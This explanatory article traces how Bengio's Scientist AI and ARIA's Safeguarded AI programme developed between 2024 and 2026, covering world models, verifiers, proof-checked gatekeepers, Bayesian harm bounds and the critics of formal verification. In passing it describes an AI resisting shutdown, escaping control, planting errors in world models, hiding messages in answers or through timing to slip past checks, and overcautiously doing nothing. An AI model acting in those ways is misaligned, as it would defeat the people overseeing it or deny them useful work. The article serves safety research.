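# Collaboration between the Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI research communities, 2024 to 2026

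## What were Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI when their founders began working together?

Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI are research efforts on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Scientist AI is a design for a system that has no goals of its own and estimates what is true and how likely an action is to cause harm. It comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning. Safeguarded AI is a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", designed it so that AI systems could run things like power grids only after passing a mathematical safety check. By February 2024 Bengio was calling Dalrymple a collaborator. In May the two published a position paper with others, and in August Bengio took a post in Dalrymple's programme.

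### What testing cannot show

Both men started with the same objection to how developers check AI systems. A developer typically puts a long list of questions to a new model, counts the unsafe answers and releases the model if the rate is low enough. The developer may also ask skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can, which is known as red-teaming. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of the ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) accepted that such tests can reveal faults. He was concerned about cases where they reveal none, because users will phrase requests in ways the testers never tried and build the model into larger software that feeds it inputs nobody foresaw. Red teams are ingenious, but they are slow and expensive and cannot try everything.

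Suppose a tester draws 10,000 questions at random from what users ask and sees no unsafe answer. The tester can then be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe answers is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers ten million questions a day could still give 3,000 unsafe answers daily. This bound holds only while users keep asking the same kinds of question, and attackers have every reason to ask different ones.

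Bengio had made nearly the same point nine months before the thesis, in his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*. He called such tests "spot checks" and added that somebody also has to decide whether each answer is harmful, and humans can judge only a small number of answers. He wanted every proposed action to be checked automatically, in its own context, before it was carried out.

Dalrymple wanted something broader, a guarantee in advance that the chance of an unsafe outcome would stay below a chosen percentage for every plausible set of starting conditions. He also left room for checks during operation. Because there may be infinitely many sets of starting conditions, no amount of sampling can provide the advance guarantee. It requires a proof, and a proof about the physical world requires a mathematical description of that world.

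### Dalrymple's gatekeeper

ARIA was barely a year old when the thesis appeared. Physics World's *UK creates 'high-risk, high reward' research funding agency* (2023) reported its formal creation, with £800m in funding, in February 2023. Before joining ARIA, Dalrymple had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, worked as a senior engineer at Twitter and spent five years working on how mathematics could make AI reliable, according to an early version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

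David "davidad" Dalrymple had already published a first draft of his plan in December 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating three jobs that a single neural network often does at once: learning how the world works, planning, and acting. People would have to understand the learned description of the world as well as they understand existing science. AI could speed up the safety check but must not affect its correctness. Dalrymple thought that if one of his assumptions proved false, this would become clear before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

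One commenter, who had tried to restate part of the plan, objected that finding a system able to pass the check is close to the whole problem of building a safe general AI. They also worried that any AI clever enough to find such a system would exploit any gaps in the theorem. ARIA's programme aimed its demonstrations at specific jobs, which greatly weakens the first objection. It weakens the second less, because a powerful search can exploit a gap in a model of the power grid as well as in a model of everything.

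The thesis, which LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page dates to 1 February 2024, relies on a few terms that also appear throughout the joint position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world. A route planner contains a simple one, which uses the roads, speed limits and usual traffic to compute when a driver who turns left now will arrive. A *safety specification* is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, such as "The lift must never move with its doors open." For AI, the specification is often an upper limit on a probability. In Dalrymple's example, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000.

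A *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether a system or an action meets the specification according to the world model. An engineer does this for a bridge by going through the drawings and comparing the calculated loads with the legal limits before building starts. A *proof certificate* is evidence for a claim, in a form that a small, trusted program can check. A completed sudoku is similar, because someone can check it in a minute without trusting the person who solved it, who may have needed an hour.

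In the gatekeeper design, experts use AI assistants to help write a world model and a safety specification for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid. People review every change to the model and specification much as programmers review code. Engineers then train a neural network to do the job. Another AI searches for a proof that the network will stay within the specification and produces a certificate. A simple program accepts or rejects the certificate, and only a network with an accepted certificate is deployed. The AI that searches for the proof can be opaque, because the checking program rejects any certificate that results from a mistake or cheating.

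The Next Web (2024) covered the launch of Safeguarded AI on 11 April 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out £59m of funding over four years, beginning with a £3.5m call in the tooling area, which builds the languages and software for models and proofs. Dalrymple drew a comparison with nuclear power and passenger aviation, where the public expects the risk to be quantified. ARIA gave the example of Britain's electricity grid, which had cost £7 billion to balance in 2022/23, so even a small improvement would be worth a great deal.

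Beyond cheaper electricity, Dalrymple hoped that one successful demonstration might lead scientists to agree that AI with quantitative guarantees was a practical path, and that societies could eventually use such systems to defend themselves against "rogue AIs" that had escaped human control. He cited a 2023 article by Bengio, among others, on that danger.

### Bengio's AI scientist

Bengio came to AI safety late, after a career spent making AI more capable. He had been in research since 1986 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled reading an advance copy of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argued that people might lose control of very capable AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because human-level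 AI seemed decades or centuries away.

ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind over what TIME reported was all winter and much of the spring. At first he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. By August his estimate for human-level AI had dropped to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, the British government asked him that autumn to chair an international report on the risks of frontier AI, so he had a tie to the UK before ARIA appointed him.

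His May 2023 post contains an early version of Scientist AI. He argued that much of the danger comes from systems that plan and act towards goals, because a goal can be malicious or can lead to subgoals such as avoiding being switched off. So he proposed an AI modelled on a scientist who never runs experiments. It would read everything and propose theories to explain what others had observed, and do nothing else. Such an AI was later called *non-agentic*, meaning that it is not built to pursue goals by acting in the world. A weather forecast is non-agentic in this sense, because it gives a 70% chance of rain but does nothing to cause the rain.

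The 2023 version of Scientist AI was not entirely non-agentic. Bengio described two neural networks. The "AI Scientist" generated theories, and a second network learned from it how to answer questions. He called the second network the "AI Agent" because anyone could ask it how to achieve a goal and act on the answer. Only the AI Scientist counted as the safest kind of AI. By the time he founded his nonprofit LawZero in 2025, his design had the non-agentic system answer questions itself. He also conceded in 2023 that a safe design would not stop anyone else from building an unsafe one, which he regarded as a problem for law and politics.

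The mathematics comes from Bayesian statistics, and the central idea is the *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the evidence. Suppose a householder finds a puddle on the kitchen floor. She might put 10% on a leaking pipe and 90% on a spilled drink. She mops it up, and an hour later it is back. A leak would produce a second puddle nine times in ten, a spill perhaps one time in twenty. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a second puddle under that theory gives 0.09 for the leak and 0.045 for the spill. The leak's share of the total is two thirds, which is its posterior probability. In symbols, with H for a theory and D for the data, P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H).

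In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a post of 26 February 2024, Bengio turned this into a rule for safety. Theories start with more weight the shorter they are to write down; in the version he suggested, each extra bit of length halves the starting weight. The data then rule out most theories, but usually several survive. Bengio argued that ordinary training tends to settle on one theory that fits and ignore the rest, so the resulting system can be confidently wrong. A cautious system would consider all the plausible theories and reject an action if any of them predicted major harm. The householder likewise declines to run an extension lead across the wet floor, and would do so even if she put the probability of a leak at 20%.

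No computer can list every possible theory, so Bengio proposed *amortised inference*, which means training a neural network to give quick, approximate answers to probability questions instead of computing each one from scratch. The approximation should improve as the network grows and trains for longer. His group later derived bounds on the probability of harm from the same starting point.

### One premise, two kinds of judge

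The two plans share the premise that an untrusted AI can be useful if something trustworthy judges its actions. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) described his Cautious Scientist AI as closely aligned with the gatekeeper. Bengio, though, had at first seen judging other AIs as the second-best use of the idea. His first choice in 2023 was an AI that does not act at all, and he also raised the possibility of banning powerful autonomous systems unless somebody proved them safe. Dalrymple's programme, by contrast, was about autonomous systems from the start.

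Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI differed over what the judge should be. In ARIA's plan, it was a written mathematical model. Dalrymple said that human teams had to audit such models before anyone could treat them as the ground truth for a proof, so the modelling language had to be readable by people as well as machines. Bengio's judge was a neural network trained to estimate probabilities. He hoped to make its theories readable too, as an additional protection, but accepted that parts of them might stay implicit.

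A proof and a learned estimator can fail in different ways. A proof holds only relative to its world model, so a system with a valid proof can still be dangerous if the people who wrote and audited the model left something out. Dalrymple wanted monitoring during operation to catch mismatches between the model and the world, and he looked for early applications that science already understood and that were predictable in principle. Bengio worried most that a learned estimator would miss a theory. If the network gives almost no weight to the true explanation, sampling from the network will not reveal the gap. His partial solution was to have the AI take in every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only what humans also miss.

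The two plans differed most in how they handled the word "harm". Under ARIA's plan, someone had to define it in the modelling language, which is manageable for a power grid (a blackout, an overloaded line) but very hard for human affairs in general. Bengio wanted the AI to consider every plausible interpretation of harm that human culture supports, rather than rely on a written definition or on labelled examples, which a network could fit while missing the meaning. His approach covers much more than a written definition, but would be much harder for an outsider to audit.

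In his February 2024 post, Bengio wrote that a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts harm would be "even better" than his own sampling methods. He credited that approach to "my collaborator David Dalrymple" and pointed readers to the ARIA thesis. He presented it as a stronger form of the same check, but did not mention that a proof about a network's learned theories guarantees something different from a proof about a model that people have audited.

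### Timeline, February 2024 to late 2026

- 1 February 2024: Dalrymple publishes the first Safeguarded AI thesis.
- 26 February 2024: Bengio posts his plan for a Cautious Scientist AI.
- April 2024: ARIA launches Safeguarded AI with £59m.
- May 2024: Bengio, Dalrymple and others publish *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.
- 7 August 2024: ARIA names Bengio Scientific Director of the programme.
- February 2025: Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI as a safer path than AI agents.
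- 3 June 2025: Bengio launches the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build Scientist AI.
- 28 November 2025: Dalrymple explains, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), why the agency has stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning area.
- May 2026: Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, confirms the move of £18m to the tooling area; Nora Ammann has by now succeeded Dalrymple as Programme Director.
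- Late November 2026: ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22m between them, and Dalrymple as Technical Advisor.

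## What did the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI commit its authors to?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* committed its seventeen authors to the view that an AI system able to do serious damage should come with an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome, and that its developer should have to show how that limit was derived. They agreed that deriving it requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but not on how to build any of these. The paper covers several research plans, including Bengio's and Dalrymple's, and it never became a joint plan of work.

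The 2024 paper grew out of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author from the research organisation FAR AI, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that Dalrymple, Bengio, Max Tegmark and others met there and realised how far their separate agendas were converging. Tegmark, a physicist, had recently written a paper on provably safe systems with Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Goldhaber and Nora Ammann helped run a series of workshops to find out what the agendas had in common.

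### How the three components make a guarantee

Joar Skalse, the paper's second author, explained in his forum summary of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, people can only write rules about which outputs may follow which inputs. They care about outcomes, so they need a model that connects outputs to outcomes. For example, a computer that controls a dam's gates might send the command "open gate 3 by 20 cm". The command alone doesn't show whether a village downstream will flood, because that depends on how full the reservoir is, how much rain is coming and how water moves through the valley.

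The specification then sets how much flood risk people will accept. Skalse stressed that a specification is more general than the reward that developers train an AI system to maximise. For example, it can forbid the system from copying itself to other computers or changing its own source code.

Even with a model and a specification, an engineer could still do no more than try the controller on one simulated storm after another, which is just testing in a simulator. The verifier has to cover everything that the model allows. If M is the world model, π the controller and ε the limit in the specification, the verifier has to establish that

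P_M(π leads to an unacceptable outcome) ≤ ε.

The small M matters most here because it shows that the probability is calculated from the model. To bound the risk for the real dam, engineers must also estimate δ, the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The verifier cannot supply this number. The real risk is at most ε + δ. If engineers have proved that ε is one in a million but estimate δ at one in a hundred, nearly all the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the model, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

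The authors answered partly with the monitoring that Dalrymple had already planned, which could switch the system off or hand control to a simpler backup. They also suggested an expiry date, after which a system would shut down or enter a safe mode unless it had passed a new check.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over them, and it allows the same options for specifications. Suppose three models of the valley fit the records, with weights of 90%, 9% and 1% based on the evidence. In the first two, the chance of a flood is 1 in 10,000. The third includes a crack in the dam, which raises the chance to 1 in 2. The controller meets a limit of 1% if the limit applies to the weighted average, which is about 0.5%, but fails if every model in the set has to stay under the limit, and the definition allows either rule.

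Dalrymple had justified such a high standard by pointing to nuclear power and aviation. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann pointed to bridges. She cited a figure that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now estimate a very small probability that a particular bridge will fail under a stated load. The comparison illustrates the standard she wants well but is less useful as a guide to reaching it. Engineers learned a great deal from bridges that collapsed, and the authors hope to avoid learning about powerful AI that way.

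### The scales, and where the two plans fall on them

The paper grades each component on its own scale. The scale for world models starts at W0, meaning no explicit model, followed by W1, a learned neural-network simulator that nobody can read. At the top level, W5, the guarantee holds in every possible world, so it does not rely on a model. The scale for verifiers starts with no checking and goes up through various kinds of testing. The levels that matter for Bengio and Dalrymple lie in between. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explains the upper verification levels in pairs.

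| Level | What it requires | An example at the dam |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | A neural network generates causal models and gives each a probability. People test it by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously. | The network proposes thousands of models of the valley and gives reasonable weight to the one that hydrologists use. |
| W3 | Human experts have fully audited the causal models, though AI may have helped to write them. | Hydrologists have checked every equation and assumption. |
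| W4 | Somebody has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. | A proof links the equations for the flow of water to the physics underneath. |
| V6–V7 | A proof that the estimate of risk would become correct if the computation ran for long enough. | "We currently expect the limit to be 1%, and more computing would bring us to the right figure." |
| V8–V9 | A proof that the risk, according to the model, is below a stated limit. | "The chance of a flood this year is at most 1%." |

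The last two rows look similar, but the difference matters to whoever has to sign off the dam. A program that works through possible theories of the valley might report a flood risk of 0.01% after an hour and the same figure a day later. On the third day it might reach the theory with the crack and raise its estimate to 0.5%. Even if there is a proof that the estimate will eventually be right, nobody could have known on the second day that the program had missed something. Ammann acknowledged this weakness and wrote that such estimates at least become more trustworthy as computing increases. However, convergence in the limit does not mean that any particular extra day will help.

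The paper rates Bengio's learned posterior at W2 on its scale for world models and says it could reach W4 with extra checks. For verification, his method best fits V6 or V7, because a network trained by amortised inference gives correct probabilities only in the limit. Dalrymple's gatekeeper is meant to reach higher levels, with audited models that match W3 and proof certificates that fit V8 or V9.

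The abstract says the verifier provides an "auditable proof certificate". Bengio's sampling method, as he had described it in February 2024, does not provide one, so if the whole paper had kept to the abstract's wording, he would have signed a definition that excluded his own proposal. The full paper makes room for his method. According to Skalse's summary, a formal proof is the most straightforward form of assurance, but if nobody can find one, a proof of convergence may take its place.

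### Three decisions the authors put off

They did not settle who would build the world model. Skalse expected that AI would probably have to generate it, and thought that people should ideally be able to interpret it. Ammann wanted human experts to write it with help from narrow AI assistants, because a scheming AI could insert errors into the model if the work were fully automated. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Skalse said that the general strategy could use either a model built by people and language models together or a black-box network that predicts only the quantities the specification mentions. He added that people might not trust the black box very much.

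The 2024 paper has an appendix on harm but no agreed definition of it. According to Skalse, people could write the specification by hand, a learning algorithm could produce it, or an AI system could draft it. Ammann thought that society should set the criteria for acceptable risk, ideally by deliberating together. That is a reasonable view about who has the right to decide, but it doesn't help an engineer turn the decision into mathematics.

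One LessWrong reader credited the paper with saying how far up the scales developers should aim at a minimum. But a level on the scale measures how good the evidence is, so even an impeccable V9 proof could establish that a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The risk figures the authors mentioned elsewhere vary widely. Goldhaber spoke of one in a million for an AI that plans for a power grid, Ammann used 1% for an overheating component, and a forum reply that is apparently Dalrymple's gave one catastrophe per millennium as an example of a reasonable threshold. These figures concern different events, so they don't contradict one another, but none came with an argument for why it was the right number.

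### Proofs about models and the physical world

Dickson (2024) gave the most detailed criticism of the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong that August. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system follows stated rules. Dickson's main objection was that such proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a complete enough set of rules for the physical world to prove much about it.

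His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even whether a short circuit might stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cited, software faults made up roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

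Ammann agreed that the guarantee is about a model, but argued that a model can be vague and still be true. A model of the dam might include only an upper limit on inflow of 900 cubic metres per second. If the controller is safe for every inflow up to that limit, it is safe for the actual inflow. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. It also addresses another of Dickson's complaints, that a proof would need complete data about the starting conditions, because a limit can cover whatever hasn't been measured.

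This reply is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to know that 900 is high enough. If they choose 900,000 to be safe, the limit will certainly be true, but no useful controller will pass. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, made this objection in a comment on Ammann's post, calling it "risible" to claim that anyone could find sound limits tight enough to be useful. Ammann had offered Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which beats most human players, as an encouraging example. Its engineers trained it in a simulation and found that three imaginary springs were a good enough substitute for the soft rubber on the bat. But as Ammann herself pointed out, the springs have no certified limit on their error. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can work well, but not whether anyone can prove that it will.

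Omohundro went further in his reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. His second point seems much more useful than his first. Another commenter answered that engineers use local approximations and measurements rather than deriving their working models from fundamental physics, then build in large margins to cover what they have missed. Nobody given only the fundamental theory could predict all the ways water freezes under pressure.

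The paper's definition sets a limit on the probability of harm, and that limit does not have to be zero. Martinez Suñe pointed this out in reply to Dickson, who had written, unfairly, that the paper's supporters mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Dickson was responding to two papers at once, and his description fits Tegmark and Omohundro's earlier one better.

### DNA, databases and human minds

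Dickson's second objection was that the most worrying threats involve living things, which are far harder to model than a dam. The 2024 paper suggests that a guarantee could keep the risk from machines that make DNA below a cautious limit. Dickson argued that to know whether a new virus is harmful, one would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

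Two co-authors replied and described different guarantees. Ammann wanted to check every protein that a virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If none did, the virus could not infect anyone. She accepted that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro, in a comment on the same post, said that he and Tegmark had never meant for a machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that nobody could make the machine produce anything else.

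Omohundro's version looks much closer to something engineers could build, because it leaves the difficult biology to the board. Ammann's version would cover sequences nobody has seen before, where the danger from AI would be greatest, but it depends on biological knowledge that nobody yet has. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that modelling of this kind was so far beyond the state of the art that he had trouble describing it. Ammann's check would also miss a danger Dickson had named, that someone could use a gene-editing tool to put a harmful sequence straight into a cell without any virus.

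One commenter on Dickson's post, who was keen on programs that carry their own proofs, thought the claims went too far even for software, which should be easier because programmers can know every bit of it. A programmer can prove that attackers will not make a program misbehave, but proving that the program will never harm anything else requires knowing the weaknesses of everything it might touch. For example, an old database server on the internet may have an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary-looking requests would trigger. Omohundro's answer, in effect, was to rebuild the world's infrastructure, including such servers, so that attackers provably cannot break it. That is a sensible aim, but making the world harder to harm is a different job from proving an AI harmless.

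Human minds are even harder, and Ammann largely conceded the point. She did not think the approach suited chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She recommended it for areas that science understands well and where small disturbances do not grow out of control, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She argued that many narrow applications could together still provide a lot of protection, especially if they secured critical infrastructure.

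Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood problems when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but about the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when they discuss why it matters. He granted that different people often make the two arguments. The authors have answered this objection least well. A safe controller for the grid would be valuable, but it would not make a general-purpose AI safe, and general-purpose AI was the reason for demanding guarantees.

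Both sides expected AI to help with the work but disagreed about which part. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs. He doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications, and feared that an AI good enough to do so would arrive too late to be useful. Ammann pointed to automated provers whose success rate on a standard test had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and to early systems that write models of simple environments as computer code. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. This prediction was correct, but it concerned finding proofs, where Dickson had also expected progress.

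By June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had listed quantitative guarantees as research worth doing, citing Dalrymple. It also noted that nobody could yet use such methods to give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

### Writing the specification

A commenter on Skalse's summary thought that even with a perfect world model, writing down what counts as safe would be about as hard as writing down everything that people value. For example, the rule would have to let an AI change someone's mind with a good argument but not drive them insane. The commenter also expected that a very cautious rule would leave the AI doing nothing at all.

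The reply, apparently from Dalrymple, accepted much of this. It called an AI that does nothing "the most likely failure mode". It also said that until the larger problem of giving AI good values is solved, the most capable systems should not influence people's minds except through the agreed results of their work. Its example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals and talk to people only from a strict script. The reply said this job would be valuable and people could probably specify it without causing the AI to do nothing, but it would not end the period of greatest danger from AI.

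Ammann described a way to use a simpler specification. The dam would have two controllers, an advanced one that gets the most out of the water and a simple one that everyone trusts. Before each step, the system checks whether the simple controller could still bring the reservoir back to a safe level if it took over shortly afterwards. If it couldn't, it takes over immediately; otherwise, the advanced controller continues. The proof then has to show only that the advanced controller never takes the reservoir past the point of recovery, not that it is safe over a whole year. This works well when engineers know what counts as recovery. It is less clear what the simple controller would be for an AI that advises a government.

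An AI might also hide a message or a trick in the details of an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposed requiring a second proof, showing that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which would convey at most one bit of information. A commenter replied that an AI might still send signals through its response time or energy use. Another asked what share of economically valuable work has a single correct answer that anyone could verify. Ammann had offered a looser requirement that would limit the AI's freedom to choose among correct answers, but she did not estimate the share.

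Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical. One of its results is that even simplified forms of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This is a concern for anyone who wants an AI to check itself, but less of a problem for the gatekeeper. A "yes" answer to an NP-complete question always has evidence that is quick to check, and the gatekeeper's trusted program only has to check that evidence.

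### A family of approaches

Critics who knew both men's work addressed the two plans separately. One commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues thought Dalrymple's world model was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. They said the model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it was checking to tell safe code from code that exploits an unknown flaw. Skalse disagreed, arguing that learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play well, and that with only the rules one could in principle prove that a chess program cannot lose within a given number of moves. The commenter's point was that the real world lacks the short rules that make this possible in chess.

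The same commenter also objected to Bengio's approach, arguing that weighting the networks that fit the data by their probability would not help if they had all learned the same misleading pattern. Training several ordinary networks and comparing their answers, the commenter said, would work about as well. Skalse replied that neural networks are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations because they don't keep track of the alternatives, and that comparing several had not helped much in practice. He admitted that nobody could know whether Bengio's approach would do better until there was a concrete algorithm to study. He added that he had been very sceptical of such methods until he talked to Bengio.

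So a leading author of the paper had only recently come to take a co-author's method seriously. That would be strange in a joint research plan, but it is much less strange in what Ammann called "a family of approaches", which share a high-level design and differ in how they carry it out. Another LessWrong reader made the same observation more critically, writing that the paper placed its authors' agendas on its scales without advocating any one of them, and that "uncharitably, it's a reformulation of the problem".

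The 17 people who signed the paper took a public position that testing alone is not enough for the most dangerous systems and that developers should bear the burden of proof. They did not take on any shared experiments, and nobody had the job of connecting one author's method to another's. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the group drafted the paper, and the organisers offered him co-authorship, but he is not among the 17. He liked the idea of using formal tools to extend current practice, but later wrote that he did not believe the agenda's core claims.

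Ammann did sketch one such connection. AI systems could search the scientific literature for theories and then reason over them by approximate Bayesian inference, along the lines of Bengio's Cautious Scientist AI. Bengio's network would then help supply material for the world models that Dalrymple wanted people to audit. She gave the idea only a couple of sentences because her post was already long.

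## What method for bounding harm did Bengio's group contribute?

Bengio's group contributed a rule for deciding whether an AI may take a proposed action, and proofs about when people can rely on it. The rule searches the theories that fit the evidence for a plausible one that predicts serious harm, and blocks the action if the risk under that theory is above a set limit. If the true theory is among the candidates and a few other conditions hold, the real risk is no higher than the figure the rule computes. The group tested the rule in a small simulated game, where it did not clearly beat a plain average of the theories' risk estimates.

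### From the February post to the August paper

In his February 2024 post on a cautious Scientist AI, Bengio argued that an AI would need to keep considering many theories even with unlimited data, because observations alone can fit several causal explanations. For example, if the pressure and temperature in a chemical tank always rise together, the plant's records may not show which one causes the other, and the difference matters once an AI starts operating the valves.

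Bengio split the safety check into two steps. A neural network estimates the posterior, and then a search looks for any theory H for which P(H, harm | action, context, data) is above a threshold. This probability that H is true and harm follows equals the posterior probability of H multiplied by the probability of harm if H is true.

Six months later, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a search could guarantee, using the three components from the joint paper with Dalrymple. The posterior over theories is the world model, a yes-or-no event called "harm" stands in for the safety specification, and the verifier checks an upper bound on the probability of that event.

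Suppose an AI at a chemical plant proposes to heat a tank, and "harm" means an explosion. Three theories about the tank fit the records so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of an explosion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture is stable | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| The mixture is slightly unstable | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| An impurity makes the mixture explosive when hot | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.111, which is the average risk across the theories. If the plant's limit is 0.2, a rule that uses the average lets the AI heat the tank. The cautious rule uses only the risk under the theory with the largest product, the impurity theory. That risk is 0.9, so the rule blocks the action.

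The February version compares the product with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it would have let the AI go ahead, because the largest product is 0.09. A theory with a weight of 0.1 could never reach that threshold, even if it predicted disaster with certainty. The August rule uses the product only to choose a theory, then compares that theory's prediction with the threshold without multiplying it by the weight.

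The paper explains the difference with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it instead acts on the most pessimistic member's estimate, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate. Real theories are not all equally credible, so the method weights them to keep a far-fetched theory from blocking everything.

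### The bound for independent data

The simpler theorem covers independent data, where every observation comes from the same fixed source and earlier observations do not affect later ones. For example, technicians might test random samples from a supplier whose process never changes. The theorem also assumes that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends, that no two make identical predictions about the observations, and that the true theory starts with a weight above zero.

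Under these conditions, a theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 implies that the true theory's weight approaches 1 as observations accumulate. After some number of observations, N, the true theory therefore has the largest weight and keeps it. The rest takes one line. Write w for a theory's weight, h for the chance of harm it predicts, and "cautious" for the theory with the largest product:

w(true) × h(cautious) ≥ w(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ w(true) × h(true)

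The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has more weight than the true one, and the right-hand one holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing both ends by w(true) gives h(cautious) ≥ h(true). Any other theory has no more weight than the true one, so its product can be larger only if it predicts more harm.

The proof shows that N exists but not how large it is, and nobody watching the AI could tell whether it had reached N. Suppose the impurity is real, but misleading samples have cut the weight of the theory that predicts it to 0.01 and raised the stable theory's to 0.69. The products are now 0.0069 for the stable theory, 0.015 for the "slightly unstable" theory and 0.009 for the impurity theory. The rule picks the "slightly unstable" theory, gives a risk of 0.05 and lets the AI heat a tank that has a 90% chance of exploding.

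The closer a false theory's predictions are to the true theory's, the more data it takes to tell them apart. For a fair coin, it takes roughly 225 tosses to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the theory that it lands heads 60% of the time, and about 23,000 against the theory that it lands heads 51% of the time. It could take just as long to distinguish a dangerous theory from a harmless one if the two differ only under rare conditions.

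### The bound when observations depend on each other

An AI that acts in the world changes what it will observe next, so its data are rarely independent, and the true theory may never receive the most weight. Bengio and colleagues build on earlier work by Cohen and others to prove a weaker result. For any small probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting weight, from the first observation onwards.

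They explain this with a stock price. Suppose three theories start with equal weights and a share costs £1 divided by the true theory's weight, so its price starts at £3. The true theory generates the data, so the price doesn't rise on average. If it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £60, an investor could buy at £3, wait to sell at £60 and expect a profit, which is impossible for such a stock. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's weight never drops below 1/60.

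No better figure is possible in general. The paper gives a case in which one unlucky first observation lowers the weight the AI gives the true theory. All later observations fit the true theory and a rival equally well, so the AI never restores the lost weight.

Dividing the largest product by δ times the true theory's starting weight gives an upper bound on the probability of harm. In the tank example, with equal starting weights and δ at 5%, this bound is 5.4, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1.

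A better version of the rule uses a shortlist. The AI ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the tank example, these fractions are 100%, 33% and 10%. The rule then gives the highest chance of harm that any theory on the shortlist predicts. If α is 0.2, the impurity theory is excluded and the result is 0.05. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps all three theories and raises the result to 0.9.

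By the theorem, if α is below δ times the true theory's starting weight, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory is always on the shortlist. In that case, the real risk never exceeds the reported risk. For three theories with equal starting weights and δ at 5%, α must be below about 0.017, which is low enough to keep the impurity theory on the shortlist.

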